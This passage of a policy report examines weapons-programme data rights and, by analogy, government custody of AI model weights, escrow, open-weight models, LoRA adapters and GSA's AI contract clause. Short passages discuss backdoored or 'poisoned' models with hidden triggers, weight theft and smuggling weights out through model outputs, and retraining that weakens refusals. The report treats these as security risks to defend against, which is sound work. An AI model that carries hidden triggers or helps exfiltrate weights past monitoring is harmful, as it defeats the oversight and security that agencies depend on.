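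The remaining two cases were about spare parts. The manufacturer of the Stryker armoured vehicle declined to sell its technical data package. The project office thought that, even if the data were available, its price would probably cancel out any savings from competition. The Air Force bought metal engine coverings for its AWACS radar aircraft from the original manufacturer, even though the Pentagon's contract management agency had judged the price unreasonable and identified another possible supplier. The Air Force might have been able to order the drawings under an existing contract, but the contractor had not always delivered them because of uncertainty over the government's rights.

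GAO did not examine whether the original decisions had been reasonable, and it gave no total for their cost. The problems it documented were mostly in depots, factories and purchasing offices, and it found that maintenance units in Southwest Asia had no systemic trouble getting technical data.

GAO recommended that programmes assess their long-term data needs before inviting bids, and consider including a priced option in the contract. A priced option lets the government buy data later at a price set at the start, while companies are still competing. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendation. Congress has since required programme managers to assess these needs, and a 2017 law directs the Pentagon, as far as practicable, to negotiate a price for data before it selects a contractor for a major weapon.

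### The F-35

The F-35 fighter shows what can happen when a very large programme puts off these decisions. The US military operates more than 800 of the jets, plans to buy about 1,700 more, and expects to spend $1.6 trillion on sustaining them through 2088, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Lockheed Martin is the main contractor for the aircraft and Pratt & Whitney for the engine. Under the early contracts, Lockheed kept ownership of the design details and software code, as POGO's *The F-35 and the Captured State* describes. (POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a watchdog group that campaigns for the military's right to repair its equipment.)

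In 2014 GAO recommended that the Pentagon work out which F-35 data rights it already owned, which data it still needed and how much that data would cost. The programme released an intellectual property strategy in July 2025, but in June 2026 GAO considered the recommendation only partly implemented.

By 2023 the F-35 programme office had planned projects to let military maintainers do more of the work, but officials told GAO that many never started because the data cost too much or negotiations with vendors took too long. In March 2023 about 55% of the aircraft in the fleet were mission capable, meaning they could fly at least one of their assigned missions, and more than 10,000 components were waiting for repair, according to Shephard Media's *GAO report reveals critical F-35 maintenance challenges impacting US fighter readiness*.

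Lockheed disputed that the government lacked data. NTD's *F-35 Stealth Fighter Only Mission Capable About half the Time* quotes a company representative as saying that the government had unlimited access to all the data for operation, maintenance, installation and training. Both accounts could be true, because the statutory right to that data excludes "detailed manufacturing or process data", which a depot sometimes needs to rebuild a part. One F-35 official told GAO that the programme might have rights to broad technical data while depot workers still lacked the rights to make repairs without the manufacturers.

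For example, maintainers told GAO that they could not repair significant corrosion without contractors, and that there were too few contractors to respond quickly. The data that Lockheed does deliver comes as fixed copies, which are often out of date by the time officials review them, so the programme pays for access to the company's own systems to see the current version.

Between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the fleet's mission capable rate fell from 67% to 44%, and the share of time that jets could perform all their missions fell from 38% to 25%. The programme office now wants about $13.7 billion more than planned through 2031, including $7.3 billion for parts and repair materials, to raise these rates to 80% and 65%. Its plan addresses every major problem GAO had identified except access to technical data.

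It would be wrong to blame most of the decline on data rights. The programme office blames years of spending on new jets at the expense of spare parts and repair capacity. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*, Lockheed said it had advanced more than $2 billion to speed up the supply of parts. GAO does not estimate how much of the lost readiness comes from missing data.

Late software also contributed to the 2025 decline. Air Force officials told GAO that the programme had accepted new jets that were not mission capable because their software was unfinished. Even if the government had owned the code, it could not have finished the software any sooner unless it also had engineers who could complete and test it.

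The military has more control over the mission data files, which help the jet's sensors recognise threats such as enemy radars. A US laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida compiles these files and can revise them as threats change, but they work only with the software on the jet. An agency that can rewrite a model's system prompt but not its weights is in a similar position.

### The same dependence in other programmes

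Vendor lock-in extends beyond the F-35. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) found it in all five programmes it examined: the F-35, the F/A-18 fighter, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker and the Virginia-class submarine. GAO had picked programmes with known data problems, so the result does not show how common lock-in is. A Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes gives a better idea. Half reported data or rights deficiencies that obstructed competition or in-house maintenance, and nearly half said the prices companies proposed for data or licences were not fair and reasonable.

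Missing data rights can affect even routine repairs. For more than a decade, F/A-18 maintainers tried and failed to buy the rights to some radio-frequency cables, and they now take the cables from grounded aircraft. A repair company would not replace a hydraulic motor in a crane on a Littoral Combat Ship without the original manufacturer present, so the ship waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick. The Army still lacks the Stryker rights it was seeking before the 2006 study. In 2024 it gave the vehicle's manufacturer a five-year technical support contract worth about $534 million without competition.

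Some programmes have recovered part of what they gave up, usually when buying something new. The Navy obtained a full technical data package for the F/A-18 when it bought the last batch of aircraft. It can share some of the data freely, but the manufacturer gets the first chance to do the work on new parts and critical safety items. When the Army chose a company to fit a new weapon system to the Stryker, it rated bidders higher if they offered more data rights, and it got a complete data package for that addition.

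Agencies also lose track of rights they have already bought. F/A-18 officials check 5% of the items in each data delivery and reject the whole delivery if they find an error. They have rejected 80% of deliveries because the contractor put improper restrictive markings on the data. In another case, the Air Force used a software tool to search old contracts and found that the government already had full rights to a troublesome F-15 part.

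### The fight over a military right to repair

Reformers want Congress to give the military the data and tools to repair its own equipment. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren and Republican Senator Tim Sheehy introduced the Warrior Right to Repair Act in 2025. *Warren, Sheehy Statement on Right to Repair Win* (2026), published by Warren's office, lists the White House, the secretaries who run the Pentagon and the Army, small businesses and veterans among the bill's supporters.

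The House and Senate each put repair provisions into their versions of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. A coalition letter from Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025) urged Congress to adopt the Senate's Section 836 rather than the House's Section 1832. The final act contained neither, and POGO's *Weekly Spotlight* (2025) blamed industry lobbyists. Congress instead passed what the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes as a compromise, Section 805, which requires the Pentagon to build a digital inventory of weapon-system technical data.

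In 2026 the reformers tried instead to change the default licence. Representative Maggie Goodlander's *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (2026), offered in the House Armed Services Committee, would give the Pentagon government purpose rights in all technical data and software that contractors deliver, so that it could share them with other companies for government work. A contractor could keep tighter restrictions only by showing "clear and convincing evidence" that it was entitled to them, including records of private funding for each item. Members of both parties supported the amendment, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026).

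Fifteen industry associations objected in a letter of 1 September 2026, published by the Intellectual Property Owners Association, IPO (2026). They argue that a company that has built its whole business on one privately funded technology will avoid the Pentagon, or sell it an older product, if a sale could expose that technology to rivals. Commercial companies often don't keep the funding records that the House version would require, so a company that paid for everything itself could still lose its restrictions because it couldn't prove that it had paid.

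The associations also say that the military already gets service manuals, troubleshooting guides and parts lists with unlimited rights, and that the new default would mainly help it set up competing production lines. *Defense Right-to-Repair Proposals Shouldn't Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, had also argued that existing rights were enough for repairs. The 2006 cases partly support the associations' distinction between repair and production. The Humvee and M4 disputes were about making more of a product, but the C-17 and F-22 disputes were about repairing aircraft the Air Force already owned. Pentagon specialists told GAO in 2025 that maintenance often requires manufacturing data, and GAO asked Congress to clarify how the law treats that data.

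Safety and liability are further difficulties. A badly made part can bring down an aircraft, and investigators may then struggle to tell whether the design or the repair was at fault. The associations also object to Section 5811, a proposed Senate amendment that would let the government ask a court to order delivery of disputed data before the contractor has appealed. They fear that a prime contractor might have to hand over a supplier's data without the supplier's permission and face liability for doing so.

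Robertson (2026), in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights*, reports that some legal scholars dispute that the proposals threaten intellectual property, because they think patents and trade secrets would still be protected. Others doubt that better data rights would improve readiness much. The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon’s “Right to Repair” Crusade* points out that missing parts accounted for 70% of the readiness shortfall in the Army's Bradley vehicles. That is a fair objection to treating data rights as a complete solution, though missing data can itself prevent the Army from finding a second supplier of parts.

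The House passed its bill, which contains the new default in Section 861, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A motion to take up the Senate's bill failed by 50 votes to 46, POGO reported in September. Section 804 of the Senate bill has a similar default, but only for noncommercial products, according to Defense Daily. The House and Senate were still reconciling the two versions in early October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Chamber opposes both defaults and supports the House's Section 862, which would create a mediation body and an intellectual property ombudsman. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no compromise text, so the new default still appears to be a proposal in early December 2026.

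The outcome could matter for AI because Goodlander's text covers software and any "other agreement" with the Pentagon, which seems to include other transactions. The House default also applies to commercial products, so it might cover weights that a developer delivers to a government computer. It covers only what the contractor delivers, so a developer could avoid it by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling only hosted access. The Senate version would probably exempt ordinary commercial models but could cover a model built specially for the military.

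### How far the comparison with AI models holds

The lesson about early leverage applies well to AI models. An agency can compare developers' terms before it chooses a model, and a developer that wants the contract has reason to offer better terms. The Army turned down the licence fees proposed for the XM-30's targeting AI before it depended on any of the companies. Refusing would have been much harder once their software was fitted to the vehicles.

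The Air Force got less data on the C-130J because it treated a military transport as an ordinary commercial product. The case for buying frontier models on commercial terms is stronger because, unlike the C-130J, they have large commercial markets. But an agency that does so may still find later that it needs rights no other customer asked for.

Agencies that buy AI models depend on the supplier for changes, as F-35 maintainers do, but technical documents would reduce their dependence less. A complete data package for a part lets a competent manufacturer reproduce it without further design work. A model is easy to copy, but no manual explains which of its billions of numbers produce a given answer or refusal. Researchers can trace some behaviour to parts of a network, but not nearly well enough to write a repair guide.

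Because weights do not corrode or need spare parts, an agency with suitable computers and people to operate them can run a copied model for years without its maker. Improving the model is much harder. The agency can fine-tune it for a narrow task, but building a better general model takes training data, experienced researchers and a great deal of computing power, none of which comes with a licence for the weights. This problem is more like the F-35's late software than its corroded panels.

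Data rights are also worth less when a system has less time left in service. If the vehicle in the earlier example had only one year left, the most the Army would gain from the data would fall from $600 million to $20 million. Developers replace their leading models within months, so permanent rights to a single version may be a poor purchase. But an agency can still depend on one developer for decades if it keeps moving to that developer's next model because switching suppliers would cost too much.

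Safety is a stronger reason to restrict changes to an AI model than to restrict most equipment repairs. A mechanic normally tries to restore a part to its approved design, and an inspector can measure the result against the drawing. Someone who retrains a model changes its behaviour on purpose and may weaken its refusals without noticing. A contract that lets an agency or another company retrain a model should also specify who tests the new version and who is responsible if it fails.

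Priced options remain useful in AI contracts, but they need to cover different things. An agency could fix a price at the outset for retraining the model on its data, for repeating that work on the next base model, and for keeping the old version available while it tests the replacement. If it fears the developer will withdraw, it could add an option to run a copy of the weights on government machines. It should also secure the right to keep its training examples and test questions.

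## Who holds the model weights

An agency needs access to a copy of the weights to use most of its rights in a model. Where that copy is stored also determines who can cut off the service and how easily someone could steal the model.

### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the developer keeps the weights on cloud servers it owns or rents, and the agency sends prompts over a network. The developer may instead give a copy to a cloud company that runs isolated data centres for government customers, often with no connection to the public internet. An agency may also run a copy on machines its own staff administer, or download an open-weight model and run it wherever it likes.

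The table shows who is technically able to exercise each of the six powers over the copy the agency uses. A licence may forbid things that are technically possible, especially copying and retraining.

| Power | Developer's own cloud | Isolated government cloud | Government machines | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Agency, while the developer keeps the service on | Agency, while the cloud operator keeps the service on | Agency | Anyone with enough computing power |
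| Copy | Developer | Cloud operator | Agency | Anyone |
| Change the weights | Developer | Cloud operator | Agency | Anyone, on their own copy |
| Inspect from inside | Developer | Cloud operator | Agency | Anyone |
| Replace | Developer | Cloud operator, once it has a new version | Agency, once it has a new version | Agency, with any model it can obtain |
| Switch off | Developer | Cloud operator | Agency | Agency, for its own copy only |

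The isolated cloud gives a great deal of power to the cloud company, which neither made the model nor uses it. The company's administrators could in principle copy the weights, which may belong to a competitor because some cloud companies also develop models. The developer has to rely on contracts, encryption and the cloud company's internal controls to prevent this. The agency still depends on the cloud company to keep the model running.

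An agency can stop its staff from using a model under any arrangement, even without access to the weights. When President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic's technology on 27 February 2026, GSA immediately suspended the company's models on USAi, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall. The Pentagon, which had built Claude into its operations, got six months to phase it out.

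### The court record on Claude Gov

The best public evidence about custody comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over that order and the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's only role in a deployment is to supply the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. After that, the company cannot reach, alter or shut down the copy in use.

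Most of the technical detail comes from an unrebutted declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The government's case changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, declared it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk in model updates.

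At a hearing that month, the government conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update a model on Pentagon systems without the Pentagon's consent, but said an audit was under way, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The government later argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version and that real-time access was not its true concern.

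In a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) added that it cannot operate or see any classifiers or monitoring on these deployments, and can influence a model only before it goes into operation. The company limited its account to "existing arrangements". It lacks access because of how the Pentagon and its contractors set up the systems, and another contract could give its engineers administrator accounts or let it run a classifier. The account also concerns national security systems, not civilian agencies that use the commercial version of Claude.

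The exact location of the copies is less clear. The District Court refers to both the Pentagon's systems and cloud providers that test each model before it is used. At least some copies therefore probably run in isolated government clouds. If so, the cloud operator may be able to shut down Claude even though Anthropic cannot.

Custody of the weights also offers no protection against behaviour already trained into them. A developer could in principle train a model to fail when it encounters a certain phrase, and the buyer would receive that fault with the weights. The court found no articulable basis for suspecting Anthropic of such a plan, and observed that many suppliers of defence software could attempt something similar. The appeals judges were more concerned about the future. Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that the Pentagon would still have a concern even without a real-time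 kill switch, because "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Holding the current weights would also not give the Pentagon the totally different model that, Katsas remarked, everyone knows it will need within three months.

### OpenAI's account of its Pentagon deployment

OpenAI describes nearly the opposite arrangement, in which it keeps its models in the cloud and runs the safety layers itself. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that OpenAI has security-cleared engineers helping the government and does not put models on edge devices, meaning computers at the point of use, such as one inside a drone. OpenAI says this design lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects the agreed limits, whereas Anthropic has no comparable way to check.

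Tillipman notes in Washington Technology the irony that the Pentagon objected to a private company constraining its use of AI, then signed an agreement that appears to give another significant operational control.

How much control OpenAI has depends on contract text it has not published. The passages it quotes concern permitted uses and do not mention the cloud, where the weights are stored or who administers the machines, so outsiders have only the company's description of these terms. OpenAI also says that later changes in law would not loosen the limits on use, but Tillipman finds limited support for this claim in the published excerpt.

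OpenAI says the models will run in classified environments, but not whose data centres it will use. When it signed the deal, its models were not yet available on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. If another company runs the classified cloud that holds the weights, OpenAI can update its safety layers only as far as that company and the Pentagon give its staff access. The "cloud only" arrangement would then be more like Claude Gov than OpenAI's account suggests.

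### Remote shutdown and recall

An agency that relies on a developer's cloud can suddenly lose access to a model. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off all customers. According to *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026), the halt lasted two weeks before Anthropic got limited permission to release Mythos 5. The government caused this shutdown, but a bankruptcy or a contract dispute could have the same effect, whereas a copy on an agency's own machines would keep running.

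The developer's power to shut down a model is also a safety measure. Suppose the developer discovers, a month after release, that its model sometimes writes hidden security flaws into code. If every copy runs in the developer's own cloud, it can withdraw the model from all customers that day. If an agency holds a copy, the developer can only warn the agency, and an official has to decide whether to stop using the model, perhaps with no approved replacement.

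The developer may also take longer to discover the flaw. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so if a flaw appears only in military work, the Pentagon has to notice and report it.

The agency could reasonably be the one to decide whether to shut down a faulty model, because it knows what depends on it. An abrupt shutdown in the middle of a rescue or a battle could do more harm than the fault. But the agency also has a reason to play down a warning about a tool it needs. A contract could require a named official to answer a developer's safety notice within a fixed time, and require that an older, tested version be kept ready as a fallback.

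### Theft and the number of copies

A thief who copies a model's weights gets most of what the developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars to create. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the thief could also strip out the model's safeguards and distribute the result. Classifiers that run outside the model would not constrain the stolen copy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original file in place, so the owner may never notice. The report also concludes that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

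Security specialists often use a scale that came out of a study by the research organisation RAND with the security company Irregular. That study identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises the scale by the attackers that each security level (SL) can probably stop:

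- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions.
- **SL5:** most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions, which in practice means the strongest states.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out how a developer might reach the top of this scale. The developer would keep the weights in enclaves that connect to outside networks only through tightly controlled gateways. No network could directly connect two enclaves. Each enclave would occupy a single building, run only authorised software and limit how much data could leave. Anything over that limit, such as a new model, would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

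A limit on outgoing data works because weights are far larger than the answers a model produces. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief could copy it out in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 1 megabit per second it would take 93 days, but the connection could still carry roughly 20,000 words of answers every second. A thief might try to hide pieces of the weights in those answers, so *Verifying LLM Inference* proposes a check on the model's outputs that would slow covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

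Each additional site that holds the weights raises the risk of theft. If each site has an independent 2% risk of theft in a year, the risk of theft from at least one of five sites is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. The real figures are unknown and certainly differ between sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also favours keeping weights in a small number of places, because inspectors who want to monitor every use of a model need to know where all the copies are.

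How much a government copy adds to the risk depends on how many places the developer already keeps the model. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that developers tend to train models on uniform, tightly controlled clusters but serve them from rented chips and shared data centres in many locations. One more copy in a well-guarded military facility may make little difference for a model already served this way, but it would matter more for an unreleased model that the developer keeps in a single building.

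Better hardware could ease the conflict between custody and security. *AI Security Priorities* describes hardware that would protect weights even in highly sensitive national security environments, where today's secure processors are insufficient. An agency might then run a model on its own premises without its staff being able to copy it. But someone must hold the keys that unlock the weights. If the hardware needs a new key from the developer after every restart, the developer can refuse to send one, and the agency is again exposed to a remote shutdown.

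### Escrow and step-in rights

An agency without its own copy of the weights can negotiate to receive one only in an emergency. Under an escrow agreement, a neutral third party holds a copy of a product and releases it to the customer after specified events. Software buyers have long used escrow for source code, so that they can maintain a program if its maker goes bankrupt or abandons it. Step-in rights let the customer run a service when the supplier fails, usually until the supplier recovers or the customer finds another. The contract passages that OpenAI has published include neither escrow nor step-in rights.

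Suppose an agency uses a hosted model to process disability claims and the developer collapses. With escrow, the agency receives the weights and has to get them working on other machines, which could take weeks. With step-in rights, the agency's staff or a contractor can take over the existing servers and keep processing claims. This also avoids creating an extra copy of the weights that could be stolen. But taking over servers that the developer shares among thousands of customers would be difficult, so step-in rights suit an isolated government cloud better.

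US bankruptcy law lets a customer keep using intellectual property it has licensed even if the bankrupt company rejects the contract, but the company does not have to keep maintaining or updating it. An agency that has bought only answers from a hosted service may have no licence to the weights for this law to protect.

Escrow takes more work for a model than for ordinary software. Developers replace their models within months, so the escrow agent needs a new deposit each time or will end up holding a version nobody uses. The agent should also load each deposit and compare its answers with those of the live service. Otherwise the government agency may discover a missing component only when it needs the model. Escrow also creates another place where the weights could be stolen, though the agent can reduce this risk by keeping the file encrypted and leaving the key with someone else.

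The hardest part is defining the events that trigger release of the weights. Bankruptcy is fairly easy to identify. But if withdrawing a model also triggers its release, a developer that recalls a dangerous model would have to give the government a permanent copy. The parties could exclude withdrawals made for safety, but a developer in a dispute over military use might then call its withdrawal a safety measure. One solution would be to release the last version that passed the agency's tests instead of the recalled one. The parties could also let an independent technical panel decide.

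### What a buyer needs besides the weights

Weights are unusable without inference code, the software that loads them, divides the arithmetic among many chips and turns the results into text. Developers often tune this code to particular hardware, so code for one maker's chips may not run on another's. The buyer also needs the model's exact design and its tokenizer, the component that converts text into the numbers the model works with.

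The chips can be the biggest obstacle. The trillion-weight model above would need 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, and a service for a large department would need many such groups of chips. An agency that plans to run a model in an emergency has to reserve the machines beforehand and pay for equipment it may never use.

After the transfer, someone has to check that the system works. The agency needs evaluation sets, which are test prompts with a way to judge the answers, and a record of how the model scored when its developer ran it. The Pentagon already has some of this for Claude Gov because it tests each version itself. A civilian agency that buys a hosted service may have nothing comparable.

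If an escrow deposit left out the classifiers and the system prompt, the agency would receive a model with fewer safeguards than the one it had been using.

Finally, the agency needs people who can operate large groups of AI chips and diagnose problems with a model's behavior, and who have security clearances if the work is secret. OpenAI's cleared engineers can provide these skills while its agreement with the Pentagon lasts, but if the agreement ends, the Pentagon will be left with whatever its own staff have learned from them. A step-in clause could therefore give the government the right to hire the developer's engineers for a period.

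### Open-weight models as an alternative

An open-weight model removes the need for escrow, because the agency can keep a copy from the start. On 24 July 2026 more than 200 companies and organisations supported such models in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, but not Anthropic. They argue that customers who can run and adapt a model themselves avoid being locked into one provider, and that outside researchers can find and repair the model's weaknesses. Many signatories sell the chips, cloud space or software that customers need to run open models.

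The signatories acknowledge that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The developer therefore cannot shut down a government's copy, but an adversary can download the same model and rehearse attacks on it in private.

Meta opened its open-weight Llama models to US defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024, as an exception to its ban on military use, and GSA arranged wider federal use in September 2025. Agencies can download open-weight models without buying anything, so purchasing records show only some of the models that agencies run.

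As of late 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed American models by some months. This gap hardly matters for sorting letters or summarising forms, but it matters more in cyber defence, where the attacker may have the newer model.

American agencies are also unlikely to get unrestricted use of the best open models. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi model alarmed officials in Washington, they considered procurement restrictions and security warnings to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios. In 2025, the Commerce Department had examined a stronger measure, adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which would block American access to their technology without a government licence.

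Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the open letter to argue against a possible ban, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the government had not listed the Chinese open-weight developers by mid-October. The argument has since continued in Congress, where the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, is urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the group cites lower costs among the models' benefits.

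Running a Chinese model on an isolated American machine would keep prompts from reaching China, but it would not remove a bias or hidden trigger that the developer had trained into the weights, and tests might miss both. The Pentagon raised the same worry about a poisoned version of Claude, but it could question Claude's American supplier and take it to court.

The June export controls on closed models increased business interest in open models, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026).

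Procurement rules are hard to apply to open models because the developer may have no contract with the agency or any of its contractors. In August 2026, the Professional Services Council, a trade group for federal contractors, told GSA that its draft AI clause would pass unworkable duties down to open-weight developers (PSC 2026). The final clause seems not to cover a company that only publishes weights, because such a company never handles government data. The agency and its integrator then have to watch for newly discovered flaws on their own, and the developer has no duty to warn them or provide a corrected version.

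## Who owns a version fine-tuned for the government

A model fine-tuned for an agency combines the developer's weights with changes that the agency paid for, often made with the agency's records. Whether the agency can keep using that version after the contract ends depends on the contract's terms and on how the developer did the fine-tuning.

### How an adapter changes a model

Most of a language model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. Each matrix turns one list of numbers, representing a piece of text, into another. Full fine-tuning can adjust every number in every matrix and produces a new set of weights as large as the original.

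An adapter leaves the matrices as they are and adds a correction to some of them. Hu and colleagues described the most common method in *LoRA* (2021), short for "low-rank adaptation". Where the base model uses a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product has the same shape as W, so the computer can add it to W number by number. Training changes only B and A, which together contain r(d + k) numbers.

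The saving comes from choosing a small r, known as the rank. With d = k = 8,192 and r = 16, the developer trains 16 × 16,384 = 262,144 adapter numbers for this matrix, about 0.4% as many as the 67,108,864 in W. At two bytes each, the adapter takes up about half a megabyte and W takes up 134 megabytes.

A low rank also limits what the correction can do. For example, an adapter with r = 1 for a three-by-three matrix might have the column (1, 2, 0) as B and the row (3, 0, 1) as A. The rows of their product are then (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Every row is a multiple of A, so an adapter of this size cannot make every possible change to the matrix's nine numbers. For many tasks the limit hardly matters. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025) found that well-configured adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind on datasets too large for their capacity.

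An adapter adjusts one particular base model, so a government can own the adapter and keep the file on its own machines but still be unable to use it without a licence to that model. The adapter may also stop working properly when the developer releases a new version of the model.

A developer can also merge an adapter into the model by saving only the sum W + BA. The merged file is as large as a fully fine-tuned model and no longer keeps the adapter separate from the original weights. An agency that expects to own the adapter should ask for B and A as separate files.

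### GSA's first ownership terms

Under the data-rights rules for ordinary contracts, the government usually gets a licence and the company keeps ownership, even if public money paid for all the work. GSA sought outright ownership through its AI clause, 552.239-7001. It circulated a first draft in January 2026 and another in March, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare recount in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026).

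In the March draft, GSA defined Custom Development as any modification, customisation, configuration or enhancement that a vendor makes specifically for the government under the contract, including the results of training or fine-tuning. The definition also covered workflows and related work products, so a system prompt written for one agency would probably have counted. It excluded anything the vendor had before the contract, or developed independently without using the government's confidential information or design specifications.

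The government would own its data and all Custom Developments. If the vendor acquired any intellectual property in government data, or in improvements or works derived from it, those rights would pass to the government "immediately upon creation". The vendor would keep the base model and get a revocable licence to use the Custom Development during the contract for the contracted work, support and maintenance, and anything else a contracting officer approved in writing.

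The vendor would have to reserve any customised model for the government's exclusive use and treat it as confidential. A developer that fine-tuned a model to find errors in one department's invoices could not sell that version to a bank without written permission. When the contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise, the vendor would have to delete the government's data and the Custom Development from all its systems, including backups and "derivatives", and certify the deletion in writing.

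GSA's draft also prohibited vendors from using government data to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve a model. Read literally, this would have stopped a developer from fine-tuning a model on an agency's records even when the agency had ordered it, but the definition of Custom Development clearly implied that such work would happen. Under the draft, an agency could have avoided the contradiction by having its contracting officer authorise the training in writing, or by agreeing different data terms with the vendor for that order.

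The March terms would have worked badly for an agency that wanted to keep its model. The draft did not expressly require the vendor to deliver a copy of the Custom Development before deleting its own, so an agency might have owned an adapter it had never received. Even with a copy, the agency would have lost the right to run the base model when the contract ended, because its licence to the vendor's AI system was irrevocable only for the length of the contract. In practice, government ownership would mainly have stopped the vendor from using the adapter for other customers.

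### The June revision and industry's objections

In a Federal Register notice of 17 June, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA invited comments on a revised draft until 3 August. Letson and colleagues report that the government would still own Custom Developments, and that vendors would still have to delete data and certify the deletion. GSA also lengthened the list of forbidden uses of government data. Vendors would not be allowed to sell or license it, or share it with parties the contract did not authorise.

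In return, GSA gave vendors more protection for what they brought to the contract. It created a category called Background Data for their existing intellectual property, such as a reference library that the model searches when it answers. Vendors would keep this material and the base model "in its original form". The exemption from disclosing model weights fits poorly with government ownership of a customised model. Crowell & Moring describe it as an exception to the documentation duties, so it may not have allowed a vendor to withhold weights that the government owned. A vendor could still have argued that it did.

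The government's licence to the base model had covered any lawful government purpose in March, but now covered only the work defined in the contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*. An agency that had a model fine-tuned for disability claims, and owned the fine-tuning, might still have needed a new agreement before using the model for pension claims.

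*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported more than 75 comments on the clause by the August deadline. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause, arguing that the agency had no independent authority to issue a government-wide rule. By its own summary, the Professional Services Council welcomed the narrower licence but still wanted GSA to reduce the government's ownership of data and intellectual property.

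BSA, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, criticized the broad definition of Custom Development in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), warning that it could cover ordinary product development. In BSA's view, a company that improves fraud detection for all its customers should not lose the right to sell that improvement elsewhere because it made small adjustments for one agency. BSA wanted any government ownership to cover only custom work that the contract specifically funded.

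That limit is reasonable, but BSA's proposed definition would have gone much further. It excluded any customisation or model improvement that the vendor "could make generally available" as part of a commercial product. A developer could in principle offer almost any fine-tuned model to other customers, so the government would have owned very little.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) propose a more balanced arrangement. The government would get unlimited rights in Custom Developments, much as it does in software it has fully funded, and the vendor could also reuse them without asking permission. This would work well for a general skill such as sorting invoices, but it would be risky for a model trained on confidential records, because the model might reproduce parts of them for another customer.

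The Coalition, an association of companies that sell commercial products to the government, also objected to the automatic transfer of rights. It feared that the government could acquire improvements to a base model, or contractors' prompt libraries and working methods, merely because processing government data had helped inspire them. BSA disliked the phrase "in its original form" because developers may change a base model during a contract and want to own the later versions too.

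### The clause GSA adopted

GSA adopted the clause in late September 2026 as a class deviation. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that contracting officers could use it at once and had to use it from 19 October. They may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to its Schedule contracts in a revision due on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause stays in force until GSA withdraws or replaces it with a formal rule.

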